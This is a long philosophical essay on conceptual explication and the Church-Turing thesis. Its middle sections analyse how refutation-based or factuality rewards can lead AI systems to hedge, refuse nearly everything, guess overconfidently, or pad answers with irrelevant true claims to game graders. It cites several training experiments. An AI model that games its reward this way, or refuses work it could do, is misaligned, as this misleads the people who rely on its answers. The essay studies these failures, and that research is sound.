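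Calling explications immune to counterexamples seems too strong. Smith will give up his belief about the coins when he learns that he got the job, so a concept of knowledge that excluded this belief would better support the generalization that knowledge lasts. Gettier's case can't refute an explication, but it can be evidence that the explication is less fruitful. How much it counts depends on how often such cases occur.

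Weinberg worries instead that many philosophers may not accept that practical considerations should help decide what knowledge is. He suggests that Carnap's approach might be better used to change the question, so that philosophers keep several concepts similar to knowledge and use each for the tasks it suits. He also thinks that safety and freedom from false steps are worth having in a belief, whether or not knowledge requires them.

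If we revise a concept instead of analyzing it, some of the analyses that survive the same counterexamples are no longer rivals. Henry is looking at the only real barn in a district full of fakes, and he believes that it is a barn. His belief doesn't seem to rest on any false step, but it isn't safe. Once we have said both of these things, we may not need to decide whether he knows.

### Has the subject changed?

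Anyone who wanted to find out whether Henry knows may feel cheated by that answer. P. F. Strawson made this complaint about Carnap's method in 1963, writing that giving rules for exact scientific concepts is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

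Pinder argues that there is more to the objection than this. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and there seems to be no reason to favor either person's judgment, so it seems to follow that it is neither. If we replace "warm" and "cold" with temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a plate's temperature doesn't depend on how it feels. But we still haven't found the mistake in the original reasoning or explained why it was tempting. In the same way, adopting a new concept of knowledge wouldn't show what is wrong with the argument that someone who might be dreaming knows nothing about the room they are in.

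Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, and that nobody criticizes a bacteriologist for using a microtome (an instrument that cuts very thin slices) instead. The philosopher Patrick Maher answered that the bacteriologist's problem wasn't about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's was about ordinary language. Pinder observes that the astronomers could safely redefine "planet" because they wanted a principled way to classify celestial bodies and weren't puzzled about the everyday concept. He also points out that Strawson's objection applies only if we discard the old concept. We can keep both, prove something about the new one, and argue that the result probably holds for the old one too because the two agree elsewhere.

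Other philosophers hold that a concept can be revised without changing the subject. Haslanger suggests that we may keep the old word if its central functions stay the same, for instance if it still helps to explain the main things people used it to describe. She adds a political condition, which depends on the aims and effects of the change. If the main function of "know" is to pick out people we can rely on for information, a revised concept that does this could still be a concept of knowledge.

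Herman Cappelen holds instead that a word can come to apply to different things while people go on discussing the same topic. We would ordinarily say that an astronomer who called Pluto a planet in 1990 and one who denies it today are both talking about planets. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, argues that appealing to a shared topic answers Strawson's objection when the appeal rests on such everyday judgments, but not when it rests on theoretical grounds.

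Belleri argues in *‘You’re changing the subject’* that three replies to the objection share a weakness, which is that they rely on a loose idea of what a subject is when the objector can always insist on a strict one. Appealing to a concept's function raises the same difficulty. If we describe the function of "know" as "saying something good about a belief", almost any replacement will preserve it, and if we describe it in enough detail, only the original concept will. It seems more useful to ask which question someone needs answered. A biologist deciding how to classify whales loses nothing if "fish" changes its meaning, but someone troubled by the argument about dreaming would still need to find out what is wrong with it if "know" were redefined.

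### Keeping revision honest

Revision can also become an excuse. A theorist whose analysis has just met a good counterexample can say it was never meant to describe the old concept, much as Delta protected his claim about polyhedra by redefining "polyhedron". Carnap proposed explication 13 years before Gettier's counterexamples, so it wasn't invented to save the justified true belief analysis from them, but a theorist can still turn to it only after an analysis has failed.

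One safeguard is to say what the new concept is for, and what would count as failure, before anyone produces a counterexample. Biologists, for example, would have had to reconsider excluding whales from the fish if whales had turned out to have more in common with cod than with cattle. The new concept should also serve its purpose better than the old one and any rival revisions, because otherwise there is no reason to switch.

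Theorists also have to admit that the new definition fails as an account of the old concept, and stop drawing conclusions that hold only for the old concept. If someone redefines knowledge as true belief, a witness who correctly guesses who robbed the bank, and believes her guess, "knows" who did it. But a jury shouldn't give her guess any more weight because the definition changed.

A new word makes this kind of slip easier to notice. Carnap used one when he called the biologists' concept *piscis*, the Latin for "fish". Haslanger says she would use other words for her categories if someone else were determined to keep "man" and "woman". She prefers the old words because she wants people to rethink identities they had regarded as positive. She states this reason openly, so others can dispute it. Delta had no comparable reason for keeping "polyhedron", since his redefinitions only protected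 the formula.

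## Would a system trained on refutation become skeptical or evasive?

A philosopher whose analysis meets a counterexample can repair the analysis, hedge it, revise the concept or give up. The response a system trained on refutation would learn depends on how its training rewards each one. It might become skeptical and propose nothing, since any proposal could fail, or become evasive and propose only claims too weak to refute.

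### What the payoffs favor

Suppose a system can put forward one of three theses about knowledge, or say nothing. The bold thesis is a complete analysis. The moderate thesis names a few things that knowledge requires, and the hedged thesis says only that knowledge usually involves something like belief. The system loses 1 point if its thesis is refuted and scores 0 if it says nothing. The figures for risk and content are only illustrative, but risk rises with content because a thesis that rules out more is easier to refute.

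| Proposal | Risk of refutation | Content | Payoff if survival pays 0 | Payoff if survival pays 1 | Payoff if survival pays the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.6 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Moderate | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Hedged | 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each payoff is the chance of surviving multiplied by the reward for surviving, minus the chance of refutation. If the reward equals the thesis's content, for example, the moderate thesis has a payoff of 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28.

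If a thesis earns no reward for surviving, silence is the best policy, because every thesis risks a loss with no chance of a gain. If every surviving thesis earns a reward of 1 regardless of its content, the hedged thesis easily scores higher than the moderate one, and "knowledge is knowledge" would score even higher. The moderate thesis scores best only if the reward increases with how much a thesis claims.

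Requiring the system to answer every time wouldn't solve the problem. If survival earns no reward and silence isn't allowed, the hedged thesis becomes the best choice. Many current training methods also score an answer only relative to other answers to the same question. Under these methods, if every answer must contain a thesis, a penalty of 1 for refutation has the same effect as a reward of 1 for survival, because a surviving thesis scores 1 more than a refuted one either way. The two schemes differ only when the system can stay silent, since silence scores the same as survival under the first and the same as refutation under the second.

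The risk in the table is the chance that someone *finds* a counterexample, which depends on the critics as well as the thesis. Suppose weaker critics cut every risk to a quarter of its value, and the reward for surviving equaled the thesis's content score. The average reward would then be 0.70 for the bold thesis and 0.52 for the moderate one. The system would learn to be bold, although the bold thesis would be no more likely to be true than before.

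A system can drift toward hedging without reasoning about its incentives or planning to hedge, because training makes higher-scoring answers a little more likely each time. It can also fail to learn the highest-scoring kind of answer if it hardly ever tries it.

### Believing truth and avoiding error

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James argued that anyone who wants knowledge has two separate aims, to believe the truth and to avoid error. Believing a truth also means avoiding the falsehood that contradicts it, but a person can avoid one falsehood and still believe another, or believe nothing at all. A system that is only penalized for refuted theses is trained to avoid error but not to believe the truth.

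James was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought this was like a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. But he thought people could safely wait for evidence when little depends on having an answer soon, as in most of science.

In the payoff model, the penalty for a refutation sets the balance between these aims. If the reward for surviving equals a thesis's content, the moderate thesis is best when the penalty is below about 2, the hedged thesis is best between 2 and 9.9, and silence is best above 9.9. So designers who reward content can still end up with an evasive or silent system if they punish mistakes too heavily. No penalty is neutral, and designers can't determine which one to choose from the refutational signal.

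Paying for content also serves James's first aim only indirectly, since an informative survivor can still be false.

### Socrates and the skeptical Academy

Much of this has a human precedent. In several of Plato's dialogues, Socrates refutes every definition his companions offer, and they part without one. In the *Laches*, the general Laches first defines courage as standing firm and not running away. Socrates replies that some soldiers fight bravely while retreating. Laches then suggests endurance, but Socrates objects that foolish endurance doesn't seem admirable. Another general, Nicias, proposes knowledge of what to fear and what to hope for, and Socrates argues that this would be the whole of virtue, not just courage. They agree that they haven't discovered what courage is.

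Socrates held some firm views, such as that it is worse to do wrong than to suffer it, and he defended them by refuting people who disagreed. In *The Socratic Elenchus* (1983), Gregory Vlastos asked how this could work. Someone asserts p. Socrates gets them to agree to q and r, then shows that together these imply that p is false. But this proves only that p, q and r can't all be true, and the person could keep p and give up q or r instead.

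Vlastos's solution was that Socrates assumed anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it. If so, a person whose moral beliefs are all consistent has no false ones. Socrates had argued for years without anyone exposing a contradiction in his own beliefs, so he took them to be consistent, and therefore true. Both steps are open to doubt. Years without an exposed contradiction are evidence of consistency but don't prove it. The step from consistency to truth depends on the assumption about what people already believe, which no number of refutations could establish.

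Plato's Academy turned to skepticism in the third century BC under Arcesilaus, who argued against whatever view anyone put to him. Cicero reports that he denied that anything could be known, even the one thing Socrates had claimed to know, that he knew nothing.

This result depended on a Stoic rule as well as on constant refutation. Arcesilaus argued mainly against the Stoics, who held that a wise person never accepts anything that might be false. He replied that a false impression can always look exactly like a true one, as when someone mistakes one twin for the other. If both claims are right, a wise person accepts nothing. Arcesilaus may only have been showing what followed from the Stoics' own rule. In the payoff model, that rule sets the penalty for error so high that no amount of content can make up for it.

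The Stoics objected that someone who accepted nothing couldn't act. Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BC, answered that people can follow impressions that seem convincing and test them more thoroughly when more is at stake. Sextus Empiricus illustrates this with a man who sees a coil of rope in a dark room, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. Looking back, he notices that it isn't moving. But snakes also keep still in cold weather, so he prods it with a stick before deciding it isn't a snake. He could still be wrong, but he has a tested view that he can act on and later give up. A system with moderate theses would be in much the same position.

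### Rewarding "I don't know"

The closest experiments use factual questions, where researchers can vary the reward for declining to answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models this way. This table gives results for one of them, which could consult retrieved documents. The first training scheme scored a right answer +1 and anything else −1. The others scored right answers +1 and wrong answers −1, but scored "I don't know" separately.

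| Value of "I don't know" in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

A model with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average by answering. Answering is therefore the better choice only if p is above 0.25 when "I don't know" scores −0.5, above 0.5 when it scores 0, and above 0.75 when it scores +0.5. As these thresholds suggest, models responded "I don't know" more often when it scored higher. On questions that almost no method could answer correctly, the model trained with a score of 0 for "I don't know" gave that response 84.5% of the time, whereas the one trained with −1 nearly always gave a wrong answer.

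The row for −1 shows the opposite danger to skepticism, which is overconfidence. If only correct answers are rewarded, silence scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. The blog post *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* argues that such training teaches models to stop admitting uncertainty. It notes that OpenAI's older model o3 made up answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. The post suggests that the same habit could lead models to answer open questions such as "Which moral theory is correct?" as if they were settled, but its author knew of nobody who had measured this. If the habit does carry over, a system that learned mathematics this way before being trained on refutation might start out overconfident, and some pressure toward caution could improve it.

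A model can learn to decline more often even when a right answer earns a larger reward than declining. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 2 for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, plus smaller rewards for the format and for reasoning that agreed with reference texts. On 300 short factual questions, one model's wrong answers fell from 78% to 58%, and its refusals rose from 20% to 41%. It answered five questions correctly both before and after training, so on these questions it had learned when to decline but not how to answer more of them correctly. In another run, declining carried a penalty of 1 instead. Refusals rose at first, because wrong answers were still penalized, but then the model went back to guessing.

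*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment and found that the balance between answering and refusing is unstable. The rewards favor refusing whenever the model's chance of being right is below two thirds. Four of the runs ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%. A fifth, which followed the published recipe more closely, ended with a rate near 0.2%. That run first trained the model to imitate worked examples, then used a lower learning rate, so that each training step changed the model less. The reward was essentially the same in all five runs, so reward alone doesn't determine what a system learns.

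When Amatya and colleagues gave 500 questions to the released version of Ren and colleagues' model, it declined 93% of them, up from 10% before training, and its right answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that figure leaves out the questions it declined. Anyone who judged a proposer of analyses by the share of its proposals that survived could likewise mistake caution for improvement, because a system could get a perfect score by proposing only a few safe theses.

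### Saying less, or saying something else

When answers are long, a model can also avoid mistakes by making fewer claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training in which a long answer earned the main reward only if reference material supported every claim in it. An extra claim could lose the reward but couldn't increase it. In a test where models answered from a supplied document, one model's share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from 35% to 82%, while its average number of claims fell from 14.2 to 6.2. A second model's share rose from 47% to 82%, while its average fell from 8.5 claims to 4.5. The researchers counted an answer with no claims as correct.

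They had included a small penalty for uninformative answers from the start, and they tried two other remedies. One rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. This hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones. The other rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original had. The model then made more claims, but it was the least accurate of the versions they compared.

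On trivia questions, one of the models also greatly reduced its wrong answers within the first 40 steps of training, and its right answers increased substantially only afterward. A refutation-trained system might likewise learn caution first, because declining to propose an analysis is much easier than finding one without counterexamples. If it did, stopping training early would leave it cautious but no better at finding such analyses.

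A later experiment by much of the same team tried a better remedy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave each question a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. Other language models wrote the checklists. The researchers then compared rewards for support, for coverage and for both. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of the checklist | Claims per answer |
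|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and a little for relevance | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone made this model's answers safer but less complete, while rewarding coverage alone made them more complete but less safe. Only a reward combining the two improved on the untrained model in both respects, and nearly three quarters of the resulting answers still contained something unsupported. The caution also affected creative writing, where there are few facts to check. The model trained only on support beat a fixed opponent at this task 11% of the time, compared with 21% before training.

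A model can also protect its accuracy score by adding true statements that don't answer the question. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it called him an immigration attorney, said that details about him weren't readily available, and listed many correct facts about immigration law. They warn that rewarding accuracy alone can shorten answers, but in their comparison of rewards, the average number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0. Part of the explanation may be their formula, which divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim earns 0.5 and an answer with nine earns 0.9.

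The extra claims didn't make the answers better. A judge preferred the new answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. When Chen and colleagues also rewarded the number of supported claims, that count rose to 38.3, but the judge preferred the new answers only 36.9% of the time. To fix this, they added a reward for answers that another model preferred to the original model's. The judge then preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time, and their accuracy was only slightly lower than with the reward for accuracy alone.

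Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this team's reward and found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. The figure was between 36% and 46% for every method that gave long answers, so it doesn't show that this reward taught the model to add filler. However, biographies with more filler did tend to receive higher rewards. Their run was also only about a tenth as long as the original. On the same tests, none of the five methods they tried improved clearly and substantially on the untrained model, so the benefits of these rewards are less certain than their side effects.

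The remedies that worked best gave the model information about what a good answer contains or which answer was better. Counting claims is an easy way to measure content, but a model can raise the count with filler or mistakes. The checklists work better because somebody has already decided what matters for each question. A checklist for an analysis of knowledge would have to list what the analysis should explain, and a search for counterexamples cannot supply that.

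### What carries over to philosophy

These experiments all check answers against reference answers, documents or web searches, so a claim fails if the checker can't find support for it, even if it is true. In a search for counterexamples, a claim passes unless somebody refutes it. A model may therefore lose reward for writing vaguely about a person's life, whereas a philosopher who writes vaguely about knowledge may be somewhat harder to refute. So the experiments probably underestimate how strongly training on refutation would favor obscure theses.

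They may also be misleading about length, because removing a doubtful claim from a biography leaves one less thing to get wrong, while removing a condition from an analysis can make it too broad. An evasive proposer of analyses might therefore not write less. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, the definitions grew longer as the attacks on them became less successful.

Another difference is that most of the short-answer experiments reward correct answers, an incentive to answer that a refutational signal doesn't provide. Even so, several models mostly stopped answering. These were small models that knew the answers to few of the questions, but nobody has a good record of producing correct analyses of knowledge either. If a system is that unlikely to succeed, a modest penalty could be enough to make it stop answering.

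Nobody appears to have trained a model on philosophical counterexamples alone. Drucker and Mahowald did no training, and Zouak and colleagues trained only a critic, in mathematics. The nearest philosophical work is *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, in which researchers trained an open model to predict an expert's ratings of critiques. The ratings came from LMCA, which Anthropic describes as 560 texts that defend a position, with 1,461 arguments against them. The researchers have not yet trained models to produce reasoning that such a judge rates highly, but they name this as a next step and expect the models to find ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

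The result of a first experiment on philosophical counterexamples is therefore uncertain. The payoff model predicts that a system will stay silent if silence carries no penalty, and hedge if it does. The factual experiments support the first prediction fairly well but the second only loosely, because models that dropped claims or added filler did not weaken their individual claims. A direct test would have to record how much each proposed analysis ruled out, as well as whether it survived counterexamples.

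### Critics that reject everything

People might also call a system skeptical if it objected to every proposal. Unlike a silent proposer, though, such a critic makes a claim with each counterexample, and the claim is often false.

Skepticism and evasion also need different remedies. A critic that gains 1 point for each valid counterexample and loses nothing for an invalid one should always object. If 9% of its counterexamples were valid, as in the last round of the Counterexample Game, it would average 0.09 points per counterexample. If it lost 1 point for each invalid one, it would average −0.82 and do better not to object. Changing the proposer's reward for content would not change the critic's incentive to object.

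The two problems can reinforce each other if the judge is too lenient with critics. Suppose a surviving thesis earns a reward equal to its content, and the judge accepts false counterexamples against 30% of the theses that would otherwise survive. The moderate thesis's risk of refutation rises from 0.2 to 0.44, and its payoff falls from 0.28 to −0.10. Its payoff turns negative once the judge wrongly rejects about 22% of the theses that should survive. At 30%, the other two theses also lose on average, so the proposer does best to say nothing, even though the system rewards content.

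Lenience of this kind is a realistic worry. Before its training, the open model in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gave scores of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of a group of model-written critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless, and to 10% of equally poor critiques by humans. After training, both figures were zero, so a fairly small number of expert ratings can correct much of this fault. The ratings are also more informative than a yes or no. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), experts rate how successful the attack is, how central the attacked point is to the position, and how much of the critique is "dead weight".

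### Cautious speech and cautious belief

Training rewards what a system says, so a silent system may not be a skeptical one. Suppose it stops proposing analyses of knowledge but still judges individual cases as well as ever, and can still tell which of two analyses is more likely to survive. Then it has learned not to commit itself in public. A skeptic in the full sense would suspend judgment as well. (Whether language models have beliefs at all is disputed, but the difference shows up in how they behave on other tasks.)

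Carneades' followers disagreed about a similar question. Clitomachus thought Carneades followed convincing impressions without believing them, while Metrodorus thought he allowed a wise person to hold opinions that might be false. They agreed about what Carneades said and did, and a training process can draw only on what a system says and does.

A 2025 experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues suggests that a model's caution can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In one run, half of the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable, and the other half didn't. When tested without that instruction, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. It had learned to decline only when told that it could. A refutation-trained system might likewise hedge during training but make bold claims when a user phrases a question differently.

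A system might avoid the choice between speech and silence by saying how confident it is. Wang and colleagues suggest training models to use a firm tone when they are confident, a tentative tone when they are less sure, and to decline otherwise. A refutational signal could reward this only in part. Suppose the system states a probability that its thesis will survive, and its penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for refutation). For any given thesis, it does best to state its honest estimate. But with the risks in the table, the hedged thesis would still have the lowest average penalty, at about 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the moderate thesis and 0.24 for the bold one.

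If the system chooses its own thesis, it will still choose a hedged one, because it can most easily predict whether a hedged thesis will survive. The method works better if someone else chooses the thesis and the system only estimates how likely it is to survive. Even then, the system would learn to estimate the chance that critics will find a counterexample, which may be very different from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

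## What made one analysis accepted, and whether AI systems could be graded on it

To reward an AI system for finding correct analyses, we would need to know what counts as a good reason to accept one. Nearly all experts accept the same analysis of calculation.

Logicians in the 1930s wanted to know what makes a function *effectively calculable*. A function here is a rule that assigns a number to each number, as squaring assigns 9 to 3. Roughly, it is effectively calculable if a person could work out any of its values with pencil and paper by following exact instructions, in a finite number of steps and without any insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes why they needed a more precise definition. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a method of this kind that would decide whether any formula of elementary logic is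 provable. Anyone who found such a method could have just presented it, but to prove that none exists, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately did in 1936, they had to say what all such methods have in common.

### What Gödel rejected and what he accepted

Church proposed that the effectively calculable functions are exactly the *lambda-definable* ones, whose values a person can find by a certain process of repeated substitution. In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, he also gave a second definition, in terms of *recursive* functions. The two definitions looked very different but picked out the same functions, and he took this as a further reason to accept them. Church wrote in a 1935 letter that Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, regarded the lambda proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church's student Stephen Kleene thought Gödel accepted the thesis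 only after seeing Turing's work.

Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, began with the person doing the calculation. He listed the limits that such a person works under:

- The paper has squares, and each square holds at most one symbol from a finite stock.
- The person can see only so many squares at once, and can shift attention only so far at each step.
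- What the person does next depends only on the symbols in view and the person's state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter.
- Each simple step changes at most one symbol.

Suppose the symbols are the ten digits, the person sees three squares at a time, and 50 states of mind matter. Each square holds a digit or is blank, so the person can be in at most 11 × 11 × 11 × 50 = 66,550 situations. A table could list what to do next in each situation, and a simple machine could follow the table. Turing described such machines, which read and write symbols on a paper tape, and argued that they can do any calculation a person can do within these limits.

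Turing had a reply to the possible objection that a state of mind is much richer than the setting of a machine. He said that the person could stop after every step, leave a note with instructions for continuing, and forget everything else, so that the note replaces the state of mind.

The limits help explain why some functions are not calculable. Without a limit on states of mind, a person could have a separate state for every possible input, with the answer built in, and every function would count as calculable.

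Gödel called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt". Church wrote that Turing's definition had the advantage of making its link with the ordinary idea of calculation immediately evident.

Yet Turing proved in an appendix that his definition and Church's pick out the same functions. So no counterexample could have given Gödel a reason to accept Turing's definition and reject Church's. Gödel seems to have been persuaded by Turing's explanation of why a person's calculations can't go beyond these functions.

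### How much each support was worth

Nobody has found a counterexample. A Turing machine can compute every effectively calculable function that anyone has checked, and Turing showed that his machines can produce the digits of π, e and many other numbers. But an earlier class of functions had looked promising too. The *primitive recursive* functions, introduced in 1923, include addition, multiplication, powers and nearly everything else in ordinary arithmetic. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that a person can calculate by rote but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive. In a later version of it, A(2, 3) is 9, A(3, 3) is 61, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

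The agreement between definitions became more impressive as logicians added others, based on rules for rewriting strings of symbols and on idealized computers. All of them defined the same class of functions, which shows at least that the class doesn't depend on a quirk of one notation. Gödel thought this important because what counts as provable does vary from one formal system to another. But the logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, since equivalent definitions are either all right or all wrong.

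The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definitions were of what a person can calculate by rote, and that a machine might conceivably do more. The agreement between the definitions therefore doesn't establish the limits of every possible machine, although the AI pioneer Allen Newell thought it did.

People can question the premises of Turing's explanation one at a time. His student Robin Gandy found it "not totally obvious" that a calculation on a flat sheet could always be moved onto a tape. Gödel later objected that the mind keeps developing, so the number of relevant states might grow without limit. But because the premises are explicit, people also know that a counterexample would have to be a calculation by rote that breaks one of the limits. This makes the failure to find one in 90 years stronger evidence for the analysis.

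### Did anyone prove it?

Turing didn't think so. He wrote that all arguments for the thesis are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and he later described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition". The philosopher Saul Kripke disagreed and gave an argument that he thought could amount to a proof:

1. A calculation is a deduction from the instructions.
2. Any deduction can be put into the language of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some".
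3. Every valid deduction in that language has a formal proof (Gödel's completeness theorem).
4. A Turing machine can find every such proof.
5. So a Turing machine can do every calculation.

The third and fourth steps are theorems, but the second is another claim that an informal idea matches a formal one. Other logicians have derived versions of the thesis from axioms about calculation, but someone then has to judge whether the axioms are right. These proofs are still useful, because a few axioms may be easier to judge than the whole thesis.

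Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but denies that Turing's work provides an analysis. Turing machines operate on marks, such as rows of strokes, so we need a notation that assigns a number to each row. Suppose no method can decide which numbers belong to a set X, and that we choose a notation in which rows with an even number of strokes stand for the members of X, in order, and rows with an odd number stand for all the other numbers. A machine could then "decide" whether a number belongs to X just by checking whether its row is even or odd. Rescorla argues that we can exclude this notation only by requiring the notation to be computable, which makes the analysis circular.

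The objection does not challenge Turing's account of calculating with symbols, and Rescorla grants that Turing machines can copy anything people do mechanically with them. But if he is right about numbers, the thesis classifies every function correctly and is still not an analysis.

Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, doubts that the concept of computability was definite enough in the 1930s for an analysis to be right about every case. One disputed case is a function that has the value 1 for any computer program that eventually stops, and no value for a program that runs forever. This function is computable by the modern definition, because you can run the program and write 1 if it stops, and there is no value to find if it never does. The philosophers Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that a proper method must also report when there is no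 value, which no method can do here. Shapiro thinks that earlier usage did not settle the matter, and that the modern definition has proved fruitful. Gödel thought instead that the sharp concept had been there all along and that Turing was the first to see it clearly.

If Shapiro is right, Turing's analysis succeeded partly by revising the concept, which Carnap called explication. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) treats it as a rare and unusually successful explication, and contrasts it with attempts to define a *feasible* calculation, one that someone could finish in practice. A common proposal is that the number of steps must grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. By that standard, a method that takes n^100 steps for an input of size n is feasible, though an input of size 2 would require about 10^30 steps. The paper concludes that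 any exact definition of "feasible" is likely to favor one use of the idea over others. So we shouldn't expect most concepts to have an analysis as compelling as Turing's.

### Reflective equilibrium

*Reflective equilibrium*, a term introduced by John Rawls, is a more general account of what supports an analysis. People start with verdicts about cases and with general principles, then adjust each to fit the other until they no longer conflict. As Carlsmith describes it, verdicts have a good deal of weight but people can give them up, and the simplicity and appeal of the principles also count.

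Ackermann's function led logicians to make both kinds of adjustment. They stopped equating the calculable functions with the primitive recursive ones, because Ackermann's function isn't primitive recursive but a person can follow the instructions for calculating it. Shapiro notes that calculating its value for the pair (5, 5) would take more particles than the universe contains, and some mathematicians had argued that functions like this aren't really computable. Logicians set that verdict aside because they wanted to study what can be calculated by following rules, given unlimited time and paper.

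The main objection is that people might reach different equilibria. Suppose a short analysis of knowledge conflicts with three of 40 verdicts, while a long one conflicts with none but has five extra conditions. One theorist thinks an extra condition is half as bad as rejecting a verdict. She gives the long analysis a penalty of 2.5 and the short one a penalty of 3, so she chooses the long one. Another theorist thinks an extra condition is just as bad as rejecting a verdict. He gives the long analysis a penalty of 5, so he chooses the short one and rejects the three verdicts. Each now has verdicts and principles that fit together, and the method provides no way to decide which weighting is right.

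Some philosophers would accept this result, at least in ethics. Carlsmith suggests that people could extend the same moral concepts in different ways when deciding whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and that none of these ways would be objectively correct. But if there is a correct answer, an equilibrium could miss it, because people who start with mistaken verdicts can make them perfectly consistent and still be mistaken.

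### Scoring verdicts on unseen cases

Researchers could use the record of verdicts to score an AI system. They would hide some of the judged cases while the system develops its analysis, then test the analysis on them. If the system had to derive a verdict on each hidden case from its analysis, it would score nothing for offering no analysis, or a circular one such as "knowledge is what a knower has". Fitting the analysis too closely to the cases it had already seen probably wouldn't help either.

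The hidden cases have to include the unfamiliar kinds, though. In 1925, the primitive recursive analysis would have got a perfect score on functions from ordinary arithmetic. Published cases are also poor tests for a language model that may have read them along with the standard verdicts, so researchers would need new ones.

Errors that the judges share are harder to deal with. If the judges all make the same mistake in 5% of cases, the correct analysis will score 95%, while one that copies their mistakes will score 100%. Hiding cases protects against random errors but not shared ones. McIntyre finds the same weakness in simplicity.

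Reusing a test also makes its scores less reliable. Suppose a system submits 1,000 worthless analyses, each of which gets any case right half the time by luck. If there are only ten hidden cases, the chance that at least one analysis gets all ten right is about 62%, and researchers who kept the highest-scoring analysis would be rewarding luck.

Even a perfect test of this kind would have given Church's definition and Turing's the same score.

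### Scoring agreement

Researchers could also train several systems separately and see whether they arrive at the same analysis. This test requires no answer key, but the systems may share mistakes because language models learn from much of the same text, including the same articles about Gettier.

Suppose two systems each answer 70% of questions correctly. In the first row of the table, they make mistakes independently, and each question has ten equally tempting wrong answers. In the second row, shared training data leads them to the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

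| Mistakes | Both right | Same wrong answer | They disagree | Chance they are right if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 1% | 50% | 98% |
| Shared | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |

Agreement is much weaker evidence in the second row, but it happens more often, in 80% of cases instead of 50%. Agreement is therefore safer as a measurement than as a reward, because rewarding it would favor the systems with shared mistakes even though they answer no more questions correctly than the others. Researchers could test for shared mistakes by asking questions with known answers and counting how often the systems give the same wrong one. They could also leave the philosophical literature on knowledge out of one system's training data and see whether it still reaches the usual analyses.

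Logicians proved that the definitions of calculability agree about every function, whereas two AI systems that agree on a thousand stories about knowledge might disagree on the next. Such a disagreement would not prove that either system had reasoned badly, since good reasoning might lead them to different reflective equilibria.

### Scoring explanations

Gödel's reaction suggests grading the explanation itself. Expert graders could ask whether it starts from something other than the list of cases it has to fit, whether its premises can be questioned separately, and whether it shows which facts hold because of which others. They could also change a premise and ask the system what follows. A system that understood Turing's argument should be able to say what would follow if a person had infinitely many states of mind, even if it had never been asked before.

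But graders may reward explanations that merely sound good. Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, worries that developers will optimize AI systems for persuasion and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but convincing philosophical arguments. One commenter replied that the problem is general, since an AI's economic policies could also look good and be bad. That seems right, but people can often see the results of a policy and change it.

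An explanation can also be excellent but wrong. Newton's mechanics explained a vast range of facts, and physicists relied on it for two centuries before they found that it fails at very high speeds. Measurements helped them discover this, but a grader of philosophical explanations usually has none.

### Plans for AI philosophers

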